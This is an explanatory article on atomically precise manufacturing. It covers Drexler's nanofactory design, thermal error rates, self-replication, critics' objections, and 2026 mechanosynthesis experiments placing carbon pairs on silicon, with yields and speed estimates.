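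The factory has two ways to bring a loaded tool to a workpiece. Drexler uses mills for parts needed in huge numbers. Their belts and rollers repeat the same motion every time, like a bottling line. He uses programmable arms for parts that vary. The arm in *Nanosystems* is short and thick and contains about 4 million atoms, according to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024).

Diamond is the usual example of how the bonds would form. Hydrogen atoms normally cap a diamond's surface and stop the carbon underneath from reacting. One tool pulls a hydrogen atom off at the chosen site, which leaves a carbon atom with an unpaired electron. Another tool then presses a small carbon-containing group against that atom. If the new bond is stronger than the group's bond to the tool, the group stays behind when the tool pulls away. The arm can also push hard enough to supply some of the energy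 that a chemist would get from heating. Afterwards the arm swaps the spent tool for a fresh one.

Larger machines join the finished parts into blocks, and still larger machines join the blocks. In Drexler's design, mechanical probes check a part's shape, and mills stop when a step fails so that they don't pass on a bad part. Spare machines then take over.

Rintamaki thinks the weak point of this checking is its assumption that failures happen fast and are easy to notice. That is plausible for a handful of atoms, where one wrong bond usually jams the mechanism, but larger systems can degrade slowly without stopping. It is also unclear how often a machine could repair its mistakes. Rintamaki expects undoing a one-atom error to be quick. But Schofield and colleagues point out that in strongly bonded solids, experimenters typically can't reposition an atom, so they have to place it correctly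 on first contact.

### Heat, stiffness and misplaced atoms

Heat keeps every part of a machine vibrating, so the tip of an arm is never exactly where the controller put it. If the arm behaves like a spring, moving the tip a distance x off target takes an energy of ½k_s x², where k_s is the stiffness, the force needed per unit of displacement. Heat supplies an average of ½kT to this kind of motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

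σ = √(kT/k_s)

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore has a σ of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of a silicon atom.

An error needs a much larger displacement than this. Drexler gives 0.15 nanometres, about the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, as a typical amount by which a tool can be off before something goes wrong. The probability of finding the tip near a point that far away, compared with the probability of finding it on target, is the Boltzmann factor exp(−k_s x²/2kT). Stiffness is in the exponent, so a modest change in stiffness has a huge effect:

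| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement σ (nm) | Energy needed to be 0.15 nm off target | Boltzmann factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 2.7 kT | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 14 kT | 1 × 10^-6 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 27 kT | 2 × 10^-12 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 54 kT | 3 × 10^-24 |

The last column gives the rate of misplaced reactions only if there is a single wrong site within reach and it reacts exactly as fast as the right one. A more reactive neighbour would raise the rate. This is why Drexler calls for stiff materials such as diamond and for short, thick arms.

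Drexler requires a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre and an energy barrier above 50 kT, and he says that errors from thermal motion could then be as rare as about one in 10^15 operations. The Boltzmann factor for 50 kT is only about 2 × 10^-22, but the tip has many chances to go wrong during each operation. Standard reaction-rate theory allows about 6 × 10^12 attempts a second at room temperature, or 6 million in an operation lasting a microsecond. Multiplying 6 million by the Boltzmann factor gives an error rate of about 10^-15, so the barrier is no larger than Drexler's figure requires.

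Ordinary chemistry tolerates much higher error rates, because chemists can purify the product afterwards. A chemist would usually be pleased with a step that worked 99% of the time, but after a thousand such steps only 0.004% of the molecules would be right. A part with millions of atoms needs far more steps. If a part takes N operations and each fails with probability p, the chance that the part is perfect is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). Suppose an arm of 4 million atoms takes one operation per atom. At an error rate of one in a million, only 2% of arms would be perfect. At one in a billion, 99.6% would be, and at one in 10^15, only one arm in 250 million would have a flaw.

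Whole products would still contain errors. In a popular account from 1991, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler gave an error rate of one in a trillion and wrote that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 trillion atoms out of place. Designers would have to make sure that no single misplaced atom could stop the product working, a kind of burden that chip designers already accept.

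These calculations cover only thermal motion. A tool can also fail because the reaction doesn't happen, a contaminant gets in, or radiation has damaged the machine. A stiffer tool does little to prevent these failures.

### How many machines would it take?

A factory that builds with carbon would have to place 5 × 10^21 atoms a second to meet Drexler's target of a kilogram in 10,000 seconds. If each device places a million atoms a second, the factory needs the 5 × 10^15 devices mentioned earlier. Tools that add several atoms at once would reduce that number in proportion.

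That many devices would take up little room. An arm of 4 million carbon atoms weighs about 8 × 10^-20 kilograms, so 5 × 10^15 of them weigh about 0.4 grams. Freitas and Merkle say that each cubic micrometre could hold thousands of arms. Even at one thousand per cubic micrometre, they would fill only about 5 cubic centimetres. If the arms worked as designed, a desktop factory would therefore have plenty of space for pipes, motors, computers and cooling.

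The rate of a million operations a second comes from a scaling law. Machine parts of the same shape and material can move at about the same speed whatever their size. An arm a metre long whose tip moves at a metre per second takes a second to cover its own length, while an arm a millionth as long takes a microsecond. Each of the small arm's operations handles a much smaller part, but the arm is smaller in the same proportion, so per gram of its own mass it can process about a million times as much material as the large arm in the same time.

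Drexler proposes combining the outputs of these tiny machines through what he calls convergent assembly. He gives the example of a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, and estimates that ten rounds would lead from the car down to molecules. A thousand pieces make a block ten pieces wide in each direction, so each round shrinks the pieces tenfold in length. Ten rounds shrink them ten-billionfold, from a metre to about a tenth of a nanometre.

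The example factory in *Nanosystems* also has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. Mills make blocks up to about a micrometre across, and arms assemble the blocks into a product about 20 centimetres across, weighing about a kilogram. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram and would take about an hour to make each product. Rintamaki remains sceptical of this part of the design, because nobody is anywhere near demonstrating convergent assembly.

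The factory would also give off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, by Drexler's calculation. Over an hour this comes to about 4 million joules, or 8 × 10^-20 joules for each atom in the product. That is only about 19 kT, so the estimate leaves little room for friction that Drexler didn't foresee. If the actual heat output were ten times higher, a one-kilogram factory would have to get rid of 11 kilowatts or run more slowly.

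### Machines that build machines

No existing industry could make 5 × 10^15 robot arms, let alone atomically precise ones. The proposal therefore depends on machines that can make more of the same machines. The Foresight Institute says that molecular manufacturing can be cheap only with self-replication or some other exponential method.

Repeated doubling produces large numbers quickly. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and so yields a billion factories in a month. Going from one device to 5 × 10^15 takes 53 doublings. Freitas and Merkle describe a simple design of Drexler's that runs at only about 200 operations a second but could still build something as complex as itself in about a day. At that pace, 53 doublings would take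 less than two months. However, they add that the design includes no way to separate the new device from its parent without disturbing the conditions inside the parent.

Faulty copies need not slow exponential growth much. If a tenth of the new machines failed and the others could identify and discard them, reaching the same total would take 57 rounds instead of 53. But the growth depends on the machines making all their own parts. If they could make everything except one bearing, somebody would have to supply 5 × 10^15 bearings. The hard part is therefore getting the first complete set of machines to work.

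A factory that can copy itself needn't resemble a living thing. Freitas and Merkle complain that people hear "replicating systems" and think of "living systems". In Drexler's factory, each device is specialized, and none can reproduce alone. Together they can make all the parts for a second factory, much as the machine tools in a well-equipped workshop can make more machine tools. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) takes the same approach, with many small fabricators that jointly build large products and should be able to duplicate the whole system.

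The factory also depends on people to supply it with purified feedstock, power, cooling and instructions. According to Phoenix, a free-living replicator of the kind people call "grey goo" would have to carry around a miniature factory, a processor for its raw materials, a small control computer and a system for harvesting what it needs. An engineer making products would have no practical reason to add any of this.

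### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The objections of Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did more than anyone else's to damage APM's reputation among scientists. He published his two best-known objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, as Rintamaki recounts.

A chemical reaction involves the neighbours of the moving atom as well as the atom itself. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection is that a machine would need something like ten manipulators in a region about a nanometre across to control all of these atoms. The manipulators wouldn't fit, he argued, because they would be made of atoms too.

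Drexler replied that mechanosynthesis needs separate control of only about three atoms, not ten, as when the tool is a single carbon monoxide molecule on the end of a microscope tip. The workpiece is a solid, so it holds most of the neighbouring atoms in place, and the tool only has to bring one reactive group to one site. This is a good answer for the machine in *Nanosystems*, but the tool's size still matters because even a slim tool can't reach the bottom of a narrow hole. A factory would have to build each part in an order that always left room for the next tool, which may rule out some structures.

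Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom will bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler answered by citing experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. These experiments show that release is sometimes possible, but each new reaction still needs a tool that holds its cargo firmly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it. If the odds of a group staying on the tool are to be one in 10^15, the Boltzmann factor implies that its bond to the workpiece must be about 35 kT stronger than its bond to the tool. That difference is roughly a quarter of the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms. Chemists can find pairs of bonds that differ by this much for some combinations of elements but not all, so the objection limits what a factory could make.

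The dispute ended in 2003 with an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with grey goo, and Drexler called for more research on complete systems. Rintamaki thinks that Drexler won the argument, but none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its investigation suggested that the exchange settled whether APM is feasible. It mostly showed that two general arguments for impossibility fail, which falls far short of showing that a factory would work.

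### Surfaces that rearrange, and the first tool

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, has raised more specific problems, including in a series of letters to Phoenix. One is that surfaces don't always keep the shape a designer gives them. An atom inside a crystal has neighbours on every side, but an atom at the surface is missing some. Surface atoms therefore often shift and bond to each other in a new pattern, which lowers their energy. On one common silicon surface, the new pattern repeats only every seven atoms in each direction. A half-built part is largely fresh surface, so it might rearrange itself before the next tool arrived.

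The usual reply is to choose a material whose surface can be kept from rearranging. Hydrogen caps keep a diamond surface close to the arrangement of the crystal below, and a tool need only remove them where it is about to work. Designers can also simulate each intermediate stage and avoid the ones that would rearrange. This is reasonable for diamond and a few similar solids, but it makes APM less general. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would only be feasible with a limited range of materials. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure that Drexler would disagree, since he only discusses a limited range.

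The other problem is how to make the first tool. Mechanosynthesis needs a tip with every atom in a known place, and the obvious way to make such a tip is mechanosynthesis itself. The tip of an ordinary scanning probe microscope is sharp, but its last few atoms may be in almost any arrangement, and that arrangement can change when the tip touches something.

*A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) gives reaction sequences for building diamond in an ultra-high vacuum with a set of scanning-probe tips. Experimenters would make the simplest tips with ordinary tools, then use those tips to make the others. If the sequences are right, this avoids the circular problem of needing the tips in order to make them. However, the paper is theoretical, and Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up. Even a perfect set of tips would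 only let a microscope build small pieces of diamond slowly. Somebody would then have to use the microscope to build the bearings, motors and arms of the first small machine.

### What reviewers made of the calculations

In 2006, at the request of Congress, the US National Research Council considered the feasibility of APM in four pages of a wider review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. It concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee found the work hard to evaluate partly because it fits neither ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly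 soon. It recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory.

Both sides can overstate how far the National Academy of Sciences report supports them. Drexler later wrote that a "conservative engineering analysis shows" that high-throughput APM is possible, and mentioned in the same sentence that the report had reviewed the analysis. A reader could easily mistake that for an endorsement. But the report also doesn't support the claim that APM breaks a law of physics. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, though, it discussed the subject on only parts of two pages, which seem to be about the assemblers Drexler proposed in 1986 rather than the factory he described in 1992.

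Rintamaki's review goes into much more technical detail. He self-published it while at Stanford, hopes APM will succeed, and has covered only the first five of the book's sixteen chapters in depth. The review is therefore informative about the physics of small moving parts but doesn't check the whole design.

Rintamaki judges Drexler's treatment of thermal motion favourably. He accepts the mathematics of positional uncertainty and agrees that quantum effects matter much less than heat for stiff parts bigger than about a nanometre. He also accepts that stiff structures are less sensitive than floppy ones to errors in the energy models that designers use.

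Rintamaki is much more worried about friction. In one model, Drexler assumes that two sliding surfaces don't deform each other. Rintamaki rejects this assumption at the atomic scale, and says later research has shown that nanoscale machines can lose energy in ways Drexler didn't anticipate. He considers this most serious for devices that depend on sliding surfaces, including the mechanical computers in *Nanosystems*, and less so for building solid objects. Experiments have shown that some very smooth surfaces slide with extremely low friction, which supports Drexler's case, but nobody knows whether a complete machine could rely on this. In general, Rintamaki thinks experiments are needed to show that a design works, though simulations can rule out bad ones.

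Drexler partly agrees about the limits of his approach. He chose rigid structures for *Nanosystems* because they are easier to model than floppy molecules, but he acknowledges that they are among the hardest to synthesise. With present technology, he writes, researchers have to choose between studying devices they could aim to make in a laboratory and devices they can model with confidence. So even reliable calculations for diamond machinery give very little guidance on how to build it.

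### The route through water

Living cells already contain molecular machines, which are soft and work in water. The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, argues that engineers should learn from them. At that scale, heat constantly knocks molecules about in water, surfaces tend to stick together, and water is so viscous that nothing coasts. These conditions would hinder a rigid gearbox, but cells make use of them. Random motion carries molecules to where they are needed, stickiness holds parts together, and flexible proteins work by changing shape.

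A diamond factory with a vacuum inside would avoid most of these conditions, so Jones's argument bears more on how to build such a factory than on whether it would work. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers Jones's criticisms about positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction. But his chapter-by-chapter review stops before mechanosynthesis, so it supports only the answer about positional uncertainty.

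Drexler has always favoured starting with soft materials. In a 1981 paper, he argued that the ability to design proteins would lead to machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015), presented at a US Department of Energy workshop, is much more specific. It describes a box-shaped machine 50 to 100 nanometres across, made of folded proteins or DNA that assemble themselves. The machine would work like a 3D printer, except that it would never pick up its building material.

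The machine moves a catalytic tool over the workpiece and activates chosen sites so they can bind one type of building block. An operator then adds those blocks to the surrounding liquid, where they drift until they meet an activated site and attach. The operator changes the liquid, the tool activates sites for the next type of block, and the cycle repeats. The machine needs no sorting rotors, internal transport or vacuum, because chemists prepare the blocks in advance and diffusion carries them to the workpiece.

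Light would drive the motors. Certain dye-like molecules change shape when they absorb light, and each change slightly alters the interaction between two sliding surfaces, by an energy of about kT. Hundreds of these molecules acting together could pull a surface forward one step at a time, and the motor would keep working if some of them failed. An operator could control motion in three directions by using three colours of light. Drexler suggests that the motors could take more than a thousand steps a second.

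Protein and DNA are much less stiff than diamond, so a machine made from them has to place larger parts further apart. Drexler calculates that with sites 1 nanometre apart, a stiffness of about 0.25 newtons per metre is enough to keep misplacements below one in 10^14. This is one-eightieth of the stiffness he requires for diamond machinery. The lower stiffness is enough because the energy needed to reach the wrong site grows with the square of the distance, and 1 nanometre is nearly seven times the 0.15 nanometres he allows for diamond. At 1 nanometre, that energy is still about 30 kT.

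Drexler suggests in his slides, with a question mark, that such machines might produce their own weight in a day. A gram of them would contain about 10^15 devices. If a block is a nanometre across and about as dense as water, each device would have to add about a million blocks a day, or 12 a second. Drexler guesses that the operator could change the type of block about once every ten seconds, so each device would have to place around 120 blocks between changes. Twelve blocks a second is slow compared with a thousand motor steps a second, but achieving it depends on the sites reacting quickly and the liquid reaching every device.

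Early products would include catalysts, sensors and filters with exact pores. Diamond machinery would come later, through generations of machines with progressively smaller blocks, denser bonding and stiffer materials. *Nanosystems* describes a similar sequence, which starts with self-assembled blocks, moves to machines that work in solution, and ends with machines that have an inert interior and can build diamond-like solids.

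Specialists disagree about whether this sequence would work. Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that the soft route was more likely to yield progress, but Jones doubted that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about starting with scanning probes. Rintamaki also prefers probes, and regards protein and DNA engineering as a dead end for high-volume APM, though it may be useful for other purposes. The soft route starts from machinery that already works in every cell, but it must eventually switch to a different kind of chemistry, probably in a different environment. The probe route uses the right materials from the start but must scale up from one slow tip to 5 × 10^15 fast ones.

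## What has been built with atomic precision so far?

Researchers have been placing single atoms since 1990. In 2026 a Canadian company reported that it had built small carbon structures on silicon by mechanosynthesis, the central step in the APM proposal. Its largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms.

Nearly all of this work uses the scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through the tiny current that crosses the gap to its tip. How close an experiment comes to APM depends partly on what the experimenter controlled. Moving an atom to a chosen spot on a surface is much easier than making a chosen covalent bond there. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold solids such as silicon and diamond together, so a nanofactory would have to make them in three dimensions.

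### Moving atoms across a surface

In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer made the IBM letters mentioned earlier by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a very cold nickel surface. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and only a weak attraction held the atoms to the metal, so the microscope tip could slide them around without making or breaking covalent bonds. Eigler and Schweizer controlled only the atoms' positions in two dimensions.

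Ten years later, Hla and colleagues used a tip to carry out every step of a chemical reaction between molecules lying on a metal surface. In such reactions, electrons from the tip break a bond in a molecule, leaving a reactive fragment. The tip then pushes two fragments together until they join. This forms a chosen covalent bond, but the product lies flat. The method also works mainly on metal surfaces, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), so it is awkward for building electronic devices.

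Other groups moved atoms vertically. In 2008 Sugimoto and colleagues swapped single atoms between a semiconductor surface and the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces rather than current, and made patterns with them. Exchanging atoms by pressing a tip against a surface is already a kind of mechanosynthesis, but it only replaces atoms in the surface and doesn't build anything on top of it.

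### Single atoms in silicon

The most useful devices so far have come from a method called hydrogen depassivation lithography, which dates from the early 1990s. Researchers cover a clean silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen, which stops the silicon from reacting. Electrons from a microscope tip then knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. Each removal leaves a "dangling bond", a silicon atom with an unpaired electron that readily bonds to something else.

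To place phosphorus, the researchers let in phosphine gas, which reacts only where the hydrogen is missing. Heating moves the phosphorus into the crystal, and a layer of silicon grown over it protects it. Schofield and colleagues date the first controlled placement of single phosphorus atoms to 2003. In 2012, Fuechsle and colleagues used the method to make a single-atom transistor, in which current passes through one phosphorus atom. Later groups made logic gates for quantum computers and small arrays that simulate how electrons behave in solids.

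The tip controls exactly which hydrogen atoms are removed, but it never touches the phosphorus. Phosphine molecules arrive from the gas in random orientations, and chemical reactions determine how each one attaches. The phosphorus ends up within about one atomic spacing of its target. Arsenic is somewhat more reliable and enters the silicon about 97% of the time. The experimenter therefore chooses where the dopant forms new covalent bonds in the solid, but not how each molecule attaches. Schofield and colleagues report this kind of precision for only a few elements.

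An operator can correct errors in a hydrogen pattern. The microscope can image the finished pattern, remove a hydrogen atom that it missed and replace one that it removed by mistake. John Randall of the Texas company Zyvex Labs, who wrote a section of the roadmap by Schofield and colleagues, calls the process digital because each bond is either present or absent, the silicon lattice defines the possible positions, and the operator can find and fix errors. No established method can correct the position of a dopant that is already inside the crystal, although other contributors to the roadmap hope that electron beams will eventually move misplaced dopants into place.

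### A blunt probe and a sharp molecule

The shape of an ordinary microscope tip is uncertain. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Its staff includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who designed the theoretical set of diamond-building tips described earlier.

In the company's "inverted-mode" microscope, the probe is blunt and serves as the workpiece. To make it, Barrera and colleagues etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat cleans and rounds the tip, leaving a flat terrace of crystalline silicon tens of nanometres across at its end. The same probe survives at least a dozen of these treatments.

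The sharp part is a molecule standing on a flat silicon surface below the probe. Chemists make it by ordinary synthesis, so every copy has the same atoms bonded in the same order. Its body is a rigid cage shaped like a fragment of diamond, with one germanium atom in place of a carbon. Three short legs bond to the silicon, and a pair of carbon atoms points upwards. An iodine atom caps the pair and stops it from reacting too early. When the blunt probe passes over the molecule, current flows through this narrow point, and the microscope records an image of the probe. Moving the probe over another molecule is like changing tools, but the operator can return directly to the same atoms on the workpiece.

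Barrera and colleagues first used the molecule to remove hydrogen. They covered the probe's terrace with hydrogen, used a higher voltage to remove the iodine from a molecule, and lined up the molecule's exposed carbon with one hydrogen atom. Then they set the voltage to zero and brought the two together. The hydrogen moved from the silicon to the carbon because it binds about 2 electronvolts more strongly there. That is about 77 kT at room temperature, well above the 35 kT a tool would need to keep errors to one in 10^15. At a larger distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer. Ordinary chemistry uses heat to overcome such barriers, but here bringing the molecule closer removes the barrier.

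Exactly one hydrogen atom came off in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the intended atom in only 20 of them. In the remaining trial the molecule broke, the next approach went too deep, and the probe lost a large patch of hydrogen. When the group then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom next to the first, it removed one in all 24 trials, and it was the intended atom in 21.

### Placing carbon in pairs

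Building also requires adding atoms, which the company reported doing in May 2026 in a paper by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The experiment uses the same molecule, which this time leaves its two carbon atoms behind.

The silicon atoms on the probe's terrace bond in pairs, and the pairs form long rows with troughs between them. The operator first uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough. This leaves two dangling bonds facing each other, which make up the prepared site. Next the operator moves the probe so that the molecule is away from the site, because the iodine could otherwise drop onto it, and raises the voltage to remove the iodine. The operator then moves the molecule back under the midpoint between the two dangling bonds.

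With the voltage at zero, the microscope brings the probe and molecule together by a set distance, pulls them apart and takes an image. It repeats this cycle, moving them 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) closer each time, until the image changes abruptly, which indicates that the molecule has lost its carbon pair. Each step is less than half the length of that pair.

According to the group's simulations, the upper carbon atom first bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the probe pulls away, the bond between the lower carbon and the germanium stretches and breaks. The carbon pair hangs briefly from the probe, then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, bridging the trough. No current flows during the process.

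Repeating the procedure with nine fresh molecules produced an X made of nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all. Cowie and colleagues also positioned a molecule under a carbon pair already in place. The two pairs formed a chain of four carbon atoms across the trough. This chain is smaller than the X but matters more, because one placed piece became the site for the next. Any machine that builds solid objects would have to repeat this step many times. In the longest such sequence, four transfers produced two four-atom chains side by side.

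The transfer also bears on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, that an atom would stay stuck to the tool. Calculations on small model molecules put the tool's germanium–carbon bond at 5.20 electronvolts and the new silicon–carbon bond at 5.14, so the pair should if anything be slightly more likely to stay on the tool. Cowie and colleagues nevertheless observe that the germanium bond tends to break, which releases the pair. Their method may overstate this tendency a little. If the silicon–carbon bond broke instead, the molecule would return to its earlier state, the image would show no change, and the microscope would repeat the attempt. The published yields probably leave out such failures. These harmless failures would only slow a factory down, but the small difference between the two bonds shows how hard it is to choose a tool from bond energies alone.

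### Choosing the site and the tool

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from June (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes pressing the same molecule against bare silicon with no prepared site, where every surface atom is reactive. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the carbon settled in any of three arrangements. In many of the other attempts, the molecule pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the results were unpredictable, the group could aim for a specific arrangement over only about five steps in a row. Covering the surface with hydrogen and opening just two sites raised the yield from 54% to 93%.

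Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule so that it would only remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The group used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, carving an L shape.

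| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom, at any site | 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Remove one hydrogen atom, at the intended site | 4 K | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Add a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two pairs to a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
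| Extend the other pair to a chain of four | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The perfect scores are for the type of reaction, not the finished result. Sometimes a single approach dislodged two silicon atoms and left one of them loose on the surface. The group showed that it could pick up the stray atom with another molecule, which is a simple form of error correction.

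### How far are these yields from a factory's?

Multiplying the four yields for the pair of four-atom chains gives about a 70% chance that the whole sequence works the first time. A hundred placements in a row, each at 93.4%, the exact yield for a single pair, would all succeed about once in 900 tries.

Altogether, 24 of the 351 carbon transfers failed, or about 7%. In his calculations for diamond machinery, Drexler assumes about one thermal error in 10^15 operations, which is lower by a factor of nearly 10^14. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experiments, because they are first attempts and Drexler's figure covers only one cause of failure. The cause is known for nine of the failures, in which the molecule took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon. Better aim or a stiffer molecule might prevent some of these.

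Even the perfect scores come from too few trials to establish that errors are very rare. After 163 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials). Confirming a rate of one in 10^15 would take about 3 × 10^15 flawless trials, or nearly 6 billion years at one trial a minute. No microscope of this kind can therefore check the error rate that the factory design relies on.

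### What the results leave open

All three papers describe work in ultra-high vacuum and extreme cold, with most experiments run at about 4 K, a few degrees above absolute zero. The silicon-removal results at 77 K are encouraging, but room temperature is almost four times as high. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K, which is little evidence of how well a half-built structure would keep its shape in a factory at room temperature.

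Only the key step is purely mechanical. Voltage removes the iodine from each molecule, and in the carbon experiments voltage pulses also prepare the site. Barrera and colleagues showed that a molecule can remove the hydrogen mechanically, but not accurately enough for a factory. Each molecule also works only once, so the operator needs a fresh one for every carbon pair. That is fine for an 18-atom pattern, but each molecule weighs about 20 times as much as the pair it carries, so placing a kilogram of carbon would use up about 20 kilograms of molecules unless they could be reloaded.

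The evidence for what the microscope made is indirect, because a tunnelling microscope maps where current flows easily and doesn't identify elements. Cowie and colleagues infer that they made carbon pairs because the image changes in the same way each time, matches a simulated image of a carbon pair, and doesn't match the surface's known defects. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) reports that the company's chemists also made the same feature on bare silicon by a different route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules. Together, these results make a good case for the carbon pairs. The case for the four-atom chain is weaker, because nobody had reported that structure before, so there was no second route to compare it with. The real image also lacks one detail of the simulated one, which the group attributes to limited resolution.

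Outside checking has barely begun. In June 2026, Future Timeline (2026) noted that the May paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and in July Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still described it as pre-publication. Blue and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot to imitate peer reviewers' comments while revising their draft, but this does not replace peer review. There seems to be no independent replication yet, and one would be difficult because it would need a custom microscope and the company's molecules.

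The yields in the table also all come from one organisation with a stake in the outcome, CBN Nano Technologies. It employs or has employed all the researchers and has filed patents on parts of the work. Its parent funder, the Canadian Bank Note Company, paid for the research together with the Canadian government. CBN Nano Technologies keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property, though it invites academics to ask for more. These interests don't in themselves make the results doubtful. The papers report their failures in useful detail, and most of the individual steps resemble things that other laboratories have done.

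### One placement a minute

Neither of the 2026 papers gives a build rate in its main text. The procedure is slow because the operator has to find a good molecule, prepare the site, line everything up and take an image after every 50-picometre step. One placement a minute is probably a generous guess. At that rate, a single proposed device that met Drexler's target of a million operations a second would be about 60 million times faster than the microscope. The proposed factory would run 5 × 10^15 of these devices at once.

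Slow speed alone wouldn't rule out building a first machine this way. Drexler's robot arm has about 4 million atoms, and a microscope placing two carbon atoms a minute without a break would place that many in just under four years. Errors would be the bigger obstacle. At today's failure rate, about 140,000 of the 2 million two-atom placements would go wrong, and the operator often couldn't undo them. Nobody has yet shown that these reactions can build a solid block of carbon rather than short chains on silicon.

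Automation could take over much of the operator's work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that builds materials by manipulating individual molecules. Despite the headline, the system moves whole molecules rather than separate atoms. Moving a molecule into place controls its position, as Eigler and Schweizer did with xenon, and doesn't require making a covalent bond. Software that can aim, check and retry without help would be just as useful for mechanosynthesis, but it wouldn't make the microscope move faster.

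Hydrogen removal is much quicker than carbon placement, because the tip can keep moving and needs no new tool for each atom. In their section of the 2025 roadmap, James Owen of Zyvex Labs and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas give a speed of about 100 atoms a second with atomic precision. A higher voltage raises this to about 1,000, but leaves the pattern with ragged edges. Drexler's target is only 10,000 times faster than the slower rate, although removing a hydrogen atom is far simpler than adding carbon.

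It is still very slow by the standards of a chip factory. A square micrometre of silicon has nearly 7 million surface atoms, so a tip removing 100 a second would need about 19 hours to clear it. Randall estimates more than 200 hours for a tool of this resolution, based on Tennant's law, a rule of thumb for how much a patterning method slows as its detail gets finer. Even at the faster rate, one tip would take about 150 million years to clear a whole 300-millimetre wafer.

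### Many tips at once

Zyvex Labs and its partners want to speed up the process by making the scanner smaller and then using many of them. In a standard microscope, a ceramic tube moves the tip, and their combined mass means the tip can respond to bumps in the surface only about 1,000 times a second. A microscopic actuator etched from silicon weighs much less and could respond about ten times faster. The Texas group has built a hybrid that uses a silicon actuator to move the tip up and down and a conventional tube to move it sideways. The hybrid has scanned at 2 micrometres a second, ten times the group's usual speed.

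Small actuators also allow many tips to work side by side. The group plans to go from one tip to two, then to a module of four or nine, and then to many copies of that module. Tips that all move sideways together would be easier to pack closely, but atomic precision may require each tip to move independently. Every tip would also need its own control circuit, a supply of around 100 volts, and software that recognises the surface before and after each pattern.

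The tips wear out. Metal atoms move on a tip even at room temperature, which changes its shape, and a crash can ruin it. Researchers are trying tips made of nitrogen-hardened tungsten and of gallium nitride, a tough semiconductor. The group now welds each metal tip onto its actuator individually, a method it acknowledges is impractical for making thousands.

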